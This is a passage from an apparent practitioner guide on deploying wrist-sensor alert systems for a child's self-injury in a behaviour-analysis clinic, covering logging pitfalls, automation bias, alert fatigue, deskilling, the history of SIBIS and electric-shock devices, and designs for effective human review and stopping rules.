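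Two people can also need opposite responses to the same behaviour. *Self-Injurious Behavior in People with Intellectual Disabilities and Co-Occurring Psychopathology*, a small pilot study that was not specifically about autism, describes two clients, M. and L., who both injured themselves. M. was most at risk in the evening, when she was alone in her room with little to distract her, possibly because memories of trauma came back. L. was most at risk on mornings with a lot of activity and contact. A system that sent a member of staff to sit with whoever triggered an alert could help M. but make things worse for L., who might need a quieter room. The researchers identified the difference from forms on which staff described each incident. A wristband would have recorded the time of day but not who else was there or what had just happened.

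Staff usually notice this failure when a pattern changes. Owen's alerts used to come during maths but now come at lunch too, and breaks no longer settle him. He holds his ear, refuses crunchy food or sleeps badly. If the cause is noise instead, the alerts tend to cluster in one place, perhaps the corridor beside the music room, and stop when he leaves it.

If alerts appear in activities that used to be calm, or double for two days running, someone who can examine Owen should check for pain and illness, and his parents should say how he has been at home. The analyst should consider changing the threshold or the plan only after these checks. Two days is a judgement call, and one day might be better for a child who can't describe pain. Staff should also note the setting of each alert they respond to, such as "hand dryer on" or "after lunch". Owen could have a card for "it hurts" next to the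 one for "break", though he would need to practise using it when nothing hurts.

### Records that no longer show what would have happened

The silent trial kept alerts from staff because once staff act on an alert, they can't tell what would have happened otherwise, and so can't tell whether the alert was right. If every alert leads to a break in daily use, staff can't tell from the log which alerts were right.

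Over 20 school days like the example, the phone buzzes 920 times, and 80 of those alerts would have come before a hit if nobody had acted on them. If the breaks prevent half of those hits, the log will show 40 alerts followed by a hit and 880 followed by nothing. The system will appear to be right 4% of the time, when it was actually right 9% of the time. If the breaks prevented every hit, all 920 alerts would look like false alarms, and a manager might switch off an effective system.

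The supplier may then use these records to train the next version. If its engineers label every alert that no hit followed as a false alarm, the program will learn to treat the signals before Owen's preventable hits as harmless. It will then stop warning about the hits that a break would prevent and keep warning about the ones it wouldn't. Labelling every break as a prevented hit is no better, because all 920 alerts then count as correct and the program has no false alarms to learn from. Prevented hits also distort the inputs of a program that uses the time since the last episode, because each one makes Owen's recent history look calmer than it would have without the break.

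This argument rests on arithmetic, not on a study of wristbands. A clinic can check for the problem by looking in its log for alerts that nobody acted on. If there are none, the analyst can't tell what usually happens after such an alert, so she can no longer judge the system.

She can get it back by having the system silence some alerts at random, perhaps one in five. The technician would not see these and would follow Owen's ordinary plan. In 20 days there would be about 184 silent alerts, with about 16 (8.7%) followed by a hit, and about 736 live ones, with about 32 (4.3%) followed by a hit. The difference between the two rates would be the value of the alerts. That estimate would still be rough after a month, because its 95% confidence interval would run from almost nothing to nearly nine percentage points, and would be wider if his episodes cluster. The analyst would need several months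 to learn much, and Owen's parents would have to agree.

Withholding warnings at random is fair only while nobody knows whether they help, and it is the wrong method for a child who could blind himself within seconds. For him, the analyst could compare moments just above the alert threshold with moments just below it, since estimates of 0.71 and 0.69 describe nearly the same situation but an adult responds only to the higher one. When training the model, the supplier should never treat alerts that staff acted on as if nobody had responded.

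### Trusting a quiet phone

The last failure happens when no alert comes. A technician who expects the phone to buzz may stop watching for warning signs such as the hum and the pushed paper. A hit is less likely when there is no alert. On the example day, about one in 30 of all moments came before a hit, compared with about one in 90 of the moments without a flag. But a new member of staff could easily take the lower risk as permission to stop watching the child and do other tasks.

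Whether the system then helps depends on how much less she watches. Suppose that without it she spots a precursor before 75% of Owen's hits. The band warns her of 60% of them, and the 40% it misses include those that happen when he has taken it off. If she keeps watching as carefully as before, she will spot three-quarters of the rest and have some warning of 90% of his hits. If she relaxes and spots only a quarter of the rest, she will have some warning of 70%, which is worse than without the system. These figures are invented, and they assume that she acts on every correct alert and that the hits the band misses are no harder to spot than the others.

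The sensors are also likely to fail when a child needs help. Romani and colleagues note that movement easily corrupts the pulse and skin conductance signals measured at the wrist. The program therefore gets poorer data from a child who is thrashing about than from one who is sitting still, and may not raise an alert for him.

After this failure, staff will tend to say, "He did it out of nowhere." The analyst should be suspicious when that phrase becomes more common. To check, she can watch video of ten hits that had no alert, or ask a second adult to observe a few lessons, and count how often Owen hummed or pushed his work away before hitting. If he usually did, the precursors are still there and the technician has stopped noticing them.

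The screen should display at most "monitoring", never "calm", "safe" or a green light, because the system has not established that Owen is calm or safe. Regular lessons without the band also help, because they show the analyst whether staff can still manage without it and give Owen's wrist a rest.

### SIBIS, which gave shocks automatically

Owen's tablet can at worst waste his time or teach him a bad habit. Engineers have also automated a far harsher response, based on a device that a parent built. In 1970 Mooza Grant, who had two autistic daughters, made a wired device that detected a blow to the head and delivered an electrical stimulus. One daughter injured herself, and NASA's *Self-injury Inhibitor* says the device stopped her head-banging at once. On NASA's advice, Grant asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University for something smaller, and the result was the Self-Injurious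 Behavior Inhibiting System, or SIBIS.

*Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System* (Newman, 1984) describes a headband containing a switch. A steel ball in the switch rolls up a slope and closes a circuit when the head accelerates at 2 g or more, twice the acceleration of a falling object. The headband then sends a coded signal to a unit strapped to the arm. If the code matches the one stored there, the unit sounds a buzzer and gives a shock lasting a tenth or a fifth of a second.

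The engineers had clinical reasons to leave therapists out. When therapists gave shocks by hand, children stopped hurting themselves in the therapy room but started again when the therapist left, because they had learned to connect the shock with her. Therapists were also slow and inconsistent. Newman wrote that a device that detected the blow "obviates the need for the therapist to observe the behavior". Supporters of automatic breaks make the same argument about speed and consistency today.

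SIBIS included some verification. The code stopped one patient's headband from shocking another. Each unit kept a count, so staff could confirm that the equipment was working by checking that the number of signals sent equalled the number of shocks given. The engineers fixed the permitted durations in the chip so that nobody could set a longer shock. They also tested the threshold and found that vigorous exercise such as tennis did not reach 2 g.

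All of these checks concern whether the machine worked as its designers intended, not why the child's head moved. In the design that Newman describes, the device would not distinguish a boy banging his head from one who had tripped into a door or been hit by a classmate, and matching counts would confirm that he had received a shock. It also could not distinguish a child who banged his head for attention from one who did so because of an abscess under a tooth. Newman mentions no limit on the number of shocks in a day.

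SIBIS went through clinical trials in 1987 and 1988 and was then available by prescription. *Clinical evaluation of the self-injurious behavior inhibiting system (SIBIS)* (Linscheid, Iwata and colleagues, 1990) reported on five people who had hit their heads or faces hard for years and whom nobody had managed to treat. The device or a therapist gave the shocks, and the researchers used reversal designs or introduced the treatment at different times in different settings. These methods are good at showing whether a treatment changes behaviour, but they aren't designed to show how many shocks followed something other than self-injury, or what the person was trying to escape.

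Later reports were favourable but covered few people. Linscheid, Pejeau and colleagues (1994) found that head-hitting was still reduced a year later and that mood and interaction had improved. Salvy, Mulick and colleagues (2004), in *Contingent electric shock (SIBIS) and a conditioned punisher eliminate severe head banging*, used the device with a preschool child. In *Multiple considerations in the long-term treatment of self-injurious behavior*, Linscheid described the large initial reductions as well documented but said that researchers had yet to study long-term use in detail.

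The accounts also disagree about how painful the shock was, and the people who received it may have been the least able to say. The 1990 evaluation and NASA both call it mild, but Newman's engineers chose their circuit because it could produce "a painful shock".

### The telephone order of 2007

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts uses shock devices that staff operate by hand. *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices for Children With Autism*, a campaigning newsletter piece from tdefender, describes electrodes strapped to residents' arms and legs and staff carrying remote controls. When staff see a behaviour listed for a resident, they press a button that gives the resident a two-second shock. According to the newsletter, the listed behaviours can include trying to take the electrodes off, so residents can be punished for refusing them.

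In August 2007, a caller posing as a supervisor telephoned one of the center's group homes and told staff to shock two teenage residents. The staff gave them dozens of shocks.

SIBIS had no person between the sensor and the shock, whereas here a person pressed the button every time. That made no difference, because the staff followed an order without checking the reason for it. They normally pressed the button after seeing a behaviour themselves, but that night they were given the reason by telephone and acted on it without establishing who was calling. A clinic has the same weakness if its only safeguard is that a person must press "confirm". The technician's confirmation adds a check only if she has seen the reason for herself.

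Owen's technician could get a milder call of this kind. A caller claiming to be from head office might tell her that Owen has had a bad morning and should be kept away from the other children, or that the supplier wants the threshold lowered today. She shouldn't have to judge whether the voice sounds right. The plan should state that nobody can order a restrictive procedure or change a rule by telephone, that she must hang up and ring the analyst on the number printed in the plan, and that she won't get into trouble for the delay. Without that assurance, a worker in her first week is more likely to obey a confident stranger than to annoy a real supervisor.

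A fixed limit would help even when the deception succeeds. The SIBIS chip limited how long a shock could last, and Owen's tablet limits the number of breaks in an hour. The hoax would have ended early, whatever the staff believed, if the device had stopped after a set number of actions and could restart only after a second person had come to look.

Matthew Israel, who founded the center, resigned in 2011 after being accused of interfering with an investigation, according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026). Clinics should protect their own records from interference. A log protects a child only if the people whose decisions it records can't edit or delete it, so clinics should send a copy to someone outside their management.

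### Whether shock devices are still legal

In 2016 the FDA proposed a ban on these devices, which shock the skin to stop self-injury or aggression, and it issued the ban in March 2020. The center, which was the only manufacturer and user, sued. A federal appeals court struck the ban down in July 2021, ruling that the law did not let the FDA ban a device for some uses while allowing it for others. Congress changed the law in 2022, and FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) proposed the ban again.

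Comments closed in May 2024. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the FDA's agenda listed a final rule for May 2026. The newsletter tdefender, citing the health news site STAT, noted that the month passed without one, and no final rule had come to light by early October 2026. The devices therefore remain legal for this use. Few people are affected. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* estimated in 2024 that about 50 people had a treatment plan that included the devices. A more recent figure in tdefender, also from STAT, is 54 of the center's 347 residents.

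The FDA bases its case on a comparison of risks and benefits. The risks it lists include burns, tissue damage, depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and learned helplessness, in which a person stops responding at all. It accepts that some people stop the behaviour immediately, but finds no good evidence that the effect lasts. It also finds that current treatments, which begin with a functional assessment and use it to build a supportive plan, generally succeed even in some of the hardest cases.

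The center's staff dispute this. In *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023) point out that a task force of the Association for Behavior Analysis International recommended keeping the treatment available for selected cases, but that the association declared it never appropriate. They argue that ideology has displaced evidence. They are right that some people's self-injury is extremely hard to treat, and a ban would require those people to change treatment. But the center's staff wrote or co-wrote four of the five new studies the FDA examined, and the agency found that those studies had many of the same weaknesses as the center's earlier submissions.

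The courts have not settled the clinical question either. Mother Jones reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in September 2023 that the center could continue. The FDA describes the ruling more narrowly, as a decision about whether a lower-court judge could reasonably find, on evidence from 2016 and earlier, that professionals had no consensus on the treatment.

The FDA concluded that the research on shock probably under-reports harm. Many of the people studied could not easily describe what was happening to them, clinicians may have blamed their disabilities for effects that the device caused, and the researchers had not planned in advance how to record harm systematically. A wristband study could have all of these problems. If Owen becomes clingy, sleeps badly or starts to flinch when a phone buzzes, staff may attribute it to autism unless the analyst has listed such changes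 beforehand and asked someone to look for them.

The proposed ban would have little effect outside the center. It covers only devices that apply a painful current to the skin to stop self-injury or aggression, and it would still allow approved research on them. According to Newman, therapists had tried loud noises, foul smells and slaps before settling on shock. The ban would not apply if a supplier programmed Owen's tablet to play a loud noise whenever the estimate passed 0.7. His analyst would have to refuse this herself, because it is a restrictive procedure that the system should never start.

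## Keeping the clinician's review effective in daily use

Owen's plan requires his technician to look at him and confirm before an alert leads to a break. In her first week she does so every time. By the end of the fifth week, at 46 alerts a day, she has had 1,150, most of them false. Each confirmation takes one tap, and by then she may be tapping before she looks, or without looking at all. The log will record the same confirmation whether or not she looked first.

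Children's hospitals similarly require a second nurse to check a dose before the child gets it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the required check. But only about 1% of checks were fully independent, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, which researchers call priming. Primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with one nurse checking alone.

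*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observations and interviews of staff in children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some staff thought the check pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right about that dose, and on most days her reasoning does no harm, so the habit is hard to break.

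Three problems can turn a technician's confirmation into a formality. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. Automation bias is too much trust in a system's output. Deskilling is getting worse at a task because a machine has been doing it. The studies described below involved doctors, nurses and other health workers, not behaviour analysts or technicians. Behaviour analysts have begun to discuss the problem. ABAI's *Ethical AI in Behavior Analysis* (2026), a notice from the field's international association, advertised a panel on keeping AI as a "hypothesis generator" and leaving decisions to people.

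### Too many alerts

Doctors override most warnings that appear when they prescribe. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or sensibly ignoring bad ones.

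*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors described reading an alert properly the first time, then recognising it by its colour or title, and finally dismissing it unread. Some became careful again after making a mistake, but later went back to dismissing alerts. They didn't always feel tired when they did so, which means a clinic can't find the problem just by asking staff whether the alerts wear them out.

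Bedside monitors are a closer comparison with Owen's wristband, because they also measure a child's body continuously. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on one general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they found that the child needed nothing further. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found an average response time of over ten minutes in a children's hospital, where fewer than 1% of alarms called for action. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) linked greater exposure to alarms that needed no action with slower responses.

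About 9% of Owen's alerts would be correct, a higher rate than for those alarms. But his warning window is three minutes, so a technician who responded as slowly as the nurses would usually arrive after the hit.

### Trusting wrong advice

In a randomised trial between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval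 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large. However, no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from one group missing good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice.

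An experiment with 223 health professionals helps to separate the two. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Both findings are worrying for a new technician with a wristband, because she can't check the estimate itself and can only look at Owen. Explanations from the program don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

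Doctors may be less likely to accept a chatbot's assessment uncritically with real patients than with written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote different notes. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. The analysis doesn't show how the doctors would have handled the harder case of a wrong assessment.

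### Whether staff lose the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling is a 2025 study of 19 Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Researchers compared examinations done before the doctors had software that highlights possible growths with those done without it after they had used it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

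A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of such software, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
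|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start, though the confidence intervals include a small loss. A fall as large as the Polish one would be an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the confidence interval for either Norwegian group. That comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also did only about 100 to 300 examinations each with the software, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 after it was removed, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

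*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* presents an argument, without data, that the Polish finding extends to mental health. The Norwegian result for inexperienced doctors may be more relevant to an ABA clinic. The software helped them while it was on, and the researchers had expected the improvement to last, but after adjustment it did not. Because most technicians leave within a year, Owen's clinic needs to teach new skills more than preserve old ones, and correct alerts alone may not teach a newcomer what Owen's hum means.

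### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

Some critics think the rules are part of the problem. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight that policies on government algorithms require. In his view, requiring it legitimises faulty algorithms, because everyone can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. For example, a supplier could justify selling a wristband that is usually wrong by saying that a technician confirms every action, and the technician would be blamed for any error she missed.

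For example, Sánchez describes a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, they found an AUROC of only 0.63. Its users had not detected the problem in routine care. Each clinician sees one patient at a time, so when a program is wrong too often across thousands of patients, its individual errors can look like bad luck.

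Human review can still work if somebody tests the people and the software together. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Abandoning the human check would also be worse for Owen, since a quick look raised the share of right actions from 7% to about 40% in the earlier calculation. Green's own remedy is to make institutions show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

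A clinic therefore can't rely on a confirmation step to compensate for a failed silent trial. The analyst should also test the claim that the technician will catch errors, just as they test the supplier's claims about accuracy.

### Six hours of alerts

Lack of time can make a review ineffective even without fatigue or bias. For example, if an analyst has 12 children on her caseload and each child's system sends 20 alerts a day, she has 240 alerts to review. If she needs 90 seconds to open each alert, look at the child by video and decide, the reviews would take six hours a day, on top of assessing children, training technicians and speaking to parents.

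Even having all six hours of the school day free would not be enough. The 240 alerts would arrive one every 90 seconds on average, and she needs 90 seconds to deal with each. Because alerts don't arrive evenly, a queue would form and she would have no spare time to clear it. With half as many alerts, arriving at random, each would wait about 45 seconds on average before she opened it. Adding her 90 seconds gives two and a quarter minutes, which is most of Owen's three-minute window, and the technician would still have to act.

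The clinic can start by removing alerts that nobody needs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system sent staff 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. Faulty rules also cause unnecessary alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal thoughts that relied on old entries in a patient's problem list, such as depression, when it should have used the reason for admission. For Owen, the clinic could suppress alerts during sports lessons if the silent trial showed that running sets them off.

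A higher threshold saves more time but misses more hits. On the example school day, a threshold that caught half of the moments before a hit, instead of 80%, cut the flags from about 545 to 187. If the alerts for all 12 children fell in the same proportion, the analyst would have 82 a day to review, which would take just over two hours. A threshold that caught only a fifth of those moments would cut the work to less than half an hour but miss most of the hits.

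The adult in the room should therefore review the alerts as they arrive, and the analyst should check a sample later. Checking one in ten means reviewing 24 alerts a day, which takes her 36 minutes. She should choose most of them at random, because a technician who picks the cases will naturally pick the ones she remembers handling well. The analyst should also see every hold, every refusal and every alert marked "I wasn't sure". To judge any of them, she needs video or a second adult's notes, since the band's readings can't show what Owen was doing.

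A sample large enough to reveal mistakes across the clinic can be too small to reveal mistakes about each child. If technicians make the wrong decision on 5% of alerts, the analyst has a 71% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a day's sample of 24. But a week's sample contains only ten alerts about Owen, so her chance of seeing a mistake about him is 40%. She should rotate the sample so that it covers one or two children thoroughly each week.

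### Making the check independent

The double-checking research suggests that people should reach their own judgement before they see anyone else's. Sánchez recommends this for doctors who use AI, although the studies he reviewed did not test it directly. It suits decisions that can wait, such as the choice of Owen's next teaching goal. His analyst can write down her own recommendation in a sentence before she opens the program's, and then look into any difference between the two.

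Judging Owen's state independently is harder with alerts, because the buzz already suggests that something is wrong. One untested solution is for the phone to buzz the same way at a few random moments each day. At every buzz, she is prompted to look at Owen and tap "calm", "upset" or "can't tell". The phone shows whether there was an alert only after she taps. If he is clearly about to hit someone, she skips the tap and helps him. The random prompts interrupt her more often, so the clinic should introduce them only after reducing the number of other alerts.

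Information about accuracy may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial not yet peer reviewed, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy. For each recommendation, they saw a score and a traffic-light colour based on three other models' ratings. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors'. The colours partly showed which recommendations were wrong, so it's unclear how much the general figure helped. Owen's technician would have only a general figure, the count of recent correct alerts on her phone.

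Planted tests check whether a reviewer is still examining proposals carefully. The system occasionally proposes an action the plan clearly forbids, such as a fifth break in an hour, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, the software blocks the action so the child is not affected. The analyst should tell staff that these tests exist and use the results for training, never for discipline.

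The evidence for planted tests is indirect. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff prepared a drug in a room with eight deliberate hazards and errors. They caught or avoided a median of six, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. This suggests that planted errors can reveal what people miss, but the simulation didn't test whether they make anyone more vigilant afterwards. A small number of tests also gives only a rough estimate of someone's performance. If a technician approves three of ten forbidden proposals, her true approval rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the analyst should combine results from several months or several staff before drawing conclusions.

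Protected time means that the clinic schedules the analyst's 36 minutes and gives her no other work during them. The wards where nurses did primed checks were short of time, and the junior doctors also blamed time pressure for the alerts they dismissed. This is good reason to expect extra time to help, but it doesn't show that it does. At a minimum, an analyst with no time scheduled for the review should not tell parents that she reviews the alerts.

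A second reviewer is worth the time only for restrictive procedures. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so double-checking all 240 daily alerts would take more than 25 hours. Selective checks may also work better. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double-checking the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs detected errors more effectively than checking every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people who check constantly start doing it without thinking.

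If someone proposes to withhold rewards from Owen as part of his plan, the second reviewer should read his records and reach a conclusion before hearing the first reviewer's. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the second review takes place afterwards, on the same day, and the reviewer watches the video before reading the technician's explanation.

### Why a 99% acceptance rate is ambiguous

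Suppose a program proposes 1,000 teaching steps in each of two clinics. In the first, 10 steps are wrong, and its technician rejects exactly those. In the second, 100 are wrong, but its technician rejects only 10 of them and lets the other 90 reach the child. The acceptance rate is 99% in both clinics, so a manager who sees only that figure can't tell which clinic has the better program or the more careful technician.

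An independent estimate of the error rate helps the analyst interpret a high acceptance rate. If reviewers who watch video of the session find that about 1% of the steps were wrong, a good supervisor should accept about 99% of them. If the technician also rejects nearly all the planted errors, the analyst has good reason to trust her. For Owen's breaks, 99% acceptance would be a bad sign, because only about 9% of his alerts are right, so a person who looks at him should usually find nothing to do.

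Low acceptance should be interpreted with the same care. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure. Their most common reason was that they would measure it again, which is a sensible response. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, therefore advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, but to also monitor how many alerts people receive, how often an alert calls for action, how quickly people respond and why they override.

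### What to monitor

CASP recommends that a provider decide in advance who monitors an AI system, how often, and how far its outputs may deviate before someone acts. The measures below apply that advice to Owen's clinic.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts confirmed, for each member of staff | Someone who approves or dismisses everything | A good program also produces high acceptance |
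| Time to decide | Taps too fast to include a look at the child | She may have been watching him already |
| Hits after rejected alerts | True alerts that staff dismiss | Rare events need months of data |
| Hits after confirmed alerts | Breaks that don't work | Staff confirm the alerts that look most serious |
| Holds per 100 hours of sessions | Alerts that make staff more forceful | Small numbers vary by chance |

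The rate of hits after rejected alerts is particularly useful, because nobody gave a break that could have prevented them. In the earlier example, 7 of every 100 alerts were true, and the technician recognised 90% of both true and false ones. Hits would then follow fewer than 1% of the alerts she rejected. If the rate is close to 7%, her review is adding almost nothing.

The analyst can't tell whether breaks work by comparing how often hits follow confirmed and rejected alerts. If hits follow 20% of confirmed alerts and 2% of rejected ones, the breaks may have caused the hits, or the technician may have correctly identified the moments when Owen was most upset. Randomly silenced alerts are a fairer comparison.

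Besides reviewing individual holds, the analyst should record how many occur each month, because a slow rise over a year might not stand out in any single review. One month with many holds means little, since a clinic that averages two a month will have four or more in about one month in seven by chance.

The clinician should read every measure separately for each child. Suppose 12 children each hit someone ten times a week before the system starts. Afterwards, 11 of them hit seven times a week and the twelfth hits 20 times. The clinic's total falls by 19%, which looks like success even though one child has got much worse.

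An audit is an occasional check that goes deeper than continuous monitoring. CASP advises regular audits by people who understand both AI and ABA and, where possible, are independent of the supplier. For Owen, an auditor could repeat part of the silent trial every few months, which would also show whether the program's accuracy is falling, as it did over successive sessions in the inpatient study. The auditor could check that each rule in the software still matches his written plan, and ask staff what they actually do when the phone buzzes.

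### When to stop

The analyst should write the stopping rules before the system goes live. Once a clinic has paid for the wristbands and trained its staff, people will find reasons to keep the system running for another month. The limits below are judgements, and she can make them stricter.

Staff turn the system off at once if:

- someone holds Owen or blocks his way after an alert and can't name anything he did beforehand
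- anyone gets hurt because of the response to an alert
- the tablet takes an action outside its limits, or a phone receives another child's alerts.

The analyst pauses it by the next day if:

- false alerts exceed the maximum she set for the silent trial on three days running
- a technician approves more than two of ten planted errors, in which case the pause applies to that technician's sessions until she has retrained
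- nobody has reviewed the sample for two weeks.

Even a missed review can justify stopping the system, because the family agreed to alerts that a clinician checks. If she has stopped checking them, the clinic is running an arrangement that nobody approved.

The system should also have an end date, perhaps 12 weeks after it starts, when the clinic removes it unless the records show a benefit that justifies the monitoring. Fewer hits, fewer holds or more unprompted requests for breaks would count as benefits. After a safety stop, only the analyst can restart the system, and she must first record what went wrong and what has changed. An operations manager can turn the system off but not back on.

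### After a software update

CASP warns that suppliers may move customers to a new version automatically, and that the new version's outputs may differ from what staff have learned to expect. It wants contracts to require notice before a supplier withdraws an old version. A clinic with predictive alerts needs notice of every change to the program, because even an improvement can make the alerts worse if the threshold stays the same.

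Suppose a new version raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 but also raises every moment's score by half a standard deviation in the bell-curve model of the example school day. If the threshold stays the same, the program catches about 95% of the moments before a hit instead of 80%, but false flags rise from 506 to about 780 a day. The supplier could truthfully announce better accuracy even though the technician would get far more alerts by phone.

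The clinic can handle an update in these steps.

1. The supplier states what has changed, including any new training data, and leaves the old version running until the clinic agrees to switch.
2. The analyst, with technical help if she needs it, runs both versions on recordings from her own clinic and compares the alerts child by child.
3. She adjusts the threshold if necessary and runs a short silent trial of the new version.
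4. She tells staff and families what will be different, and asks the families for consent again if the system will collect new data or do something new.
5. She starts with one or two children and reviews a larger sample for the first two weeks. The clinic keeps the old version available in case she needs to go back.

Security fixes may be too urgent to wait for the analyst's tests, so the supplier should release them separately from changes to the predictions. If it can't, the clinic can install the combined update and silence the alerts until the analyst has tested it.

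### Reporting what goes wrong

A technician who reports that she approved a break without looking gives the clinic valuable information, but she will not report again if she gets into trouble for it. CASP says that staff should be able to report AI errors through the clinic's existing incident system without fear of reprisal, and that they should be told what happened as a result. It also expects suppliers to provide documents and support for investigating these errors.

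The form should be short enough to finish between sessions. It should record the time, what the system did, what the adult did and what happened to Owen. The log can supply the software version and the estimate. Staff should also report near misses, such as an alert that almost led to a hold, because they are more common than injuries and reveal the same weaknesses. Individual false alerts don't need a report, since the system already counts them and staff would abandon the scheme if they had to fill in 42 forms a day.

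The analyst reads urgent reports the same day and tells Owen's parents about any that involve him. Once a month she checks the reports for repeated problems. If three technicians each report a confusing message, the problem is probably with the screen, and retraining the technicians would not fix it.

### Practice without the system

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European transplant society, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice so that doctors keep their own judgement. It also warns about "never-skilling", in which people rely on AI before they have learned the job. Both the recommendation and the warning are precautions, and the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill people lose.

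In Owen's clinic, a new technician should learn to recognise his hum and the way he pushes his paper away before she gets the phone. She could watch ten short recordings with the analyst and mark the moment she would offer the card. When her marks agree with the analyst's on most of the recordings, she can start to receive alerts. She repeats the exercise with new recordings every three months. If she agrees with the analyst less often than before, she works without the phone for a while, with an experienced colleague beside her.

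In addition to its lessons without the band, the clinic should hold whole days with the system off for everyone. On those days staff use the ordinary plan and the paper break card, as they would in a network failure. If staff dread these days, or if hits go up sharply, they depend on the alerts, and the analyst needs to rebuild their skills before a flat battery leaves them without alerts.
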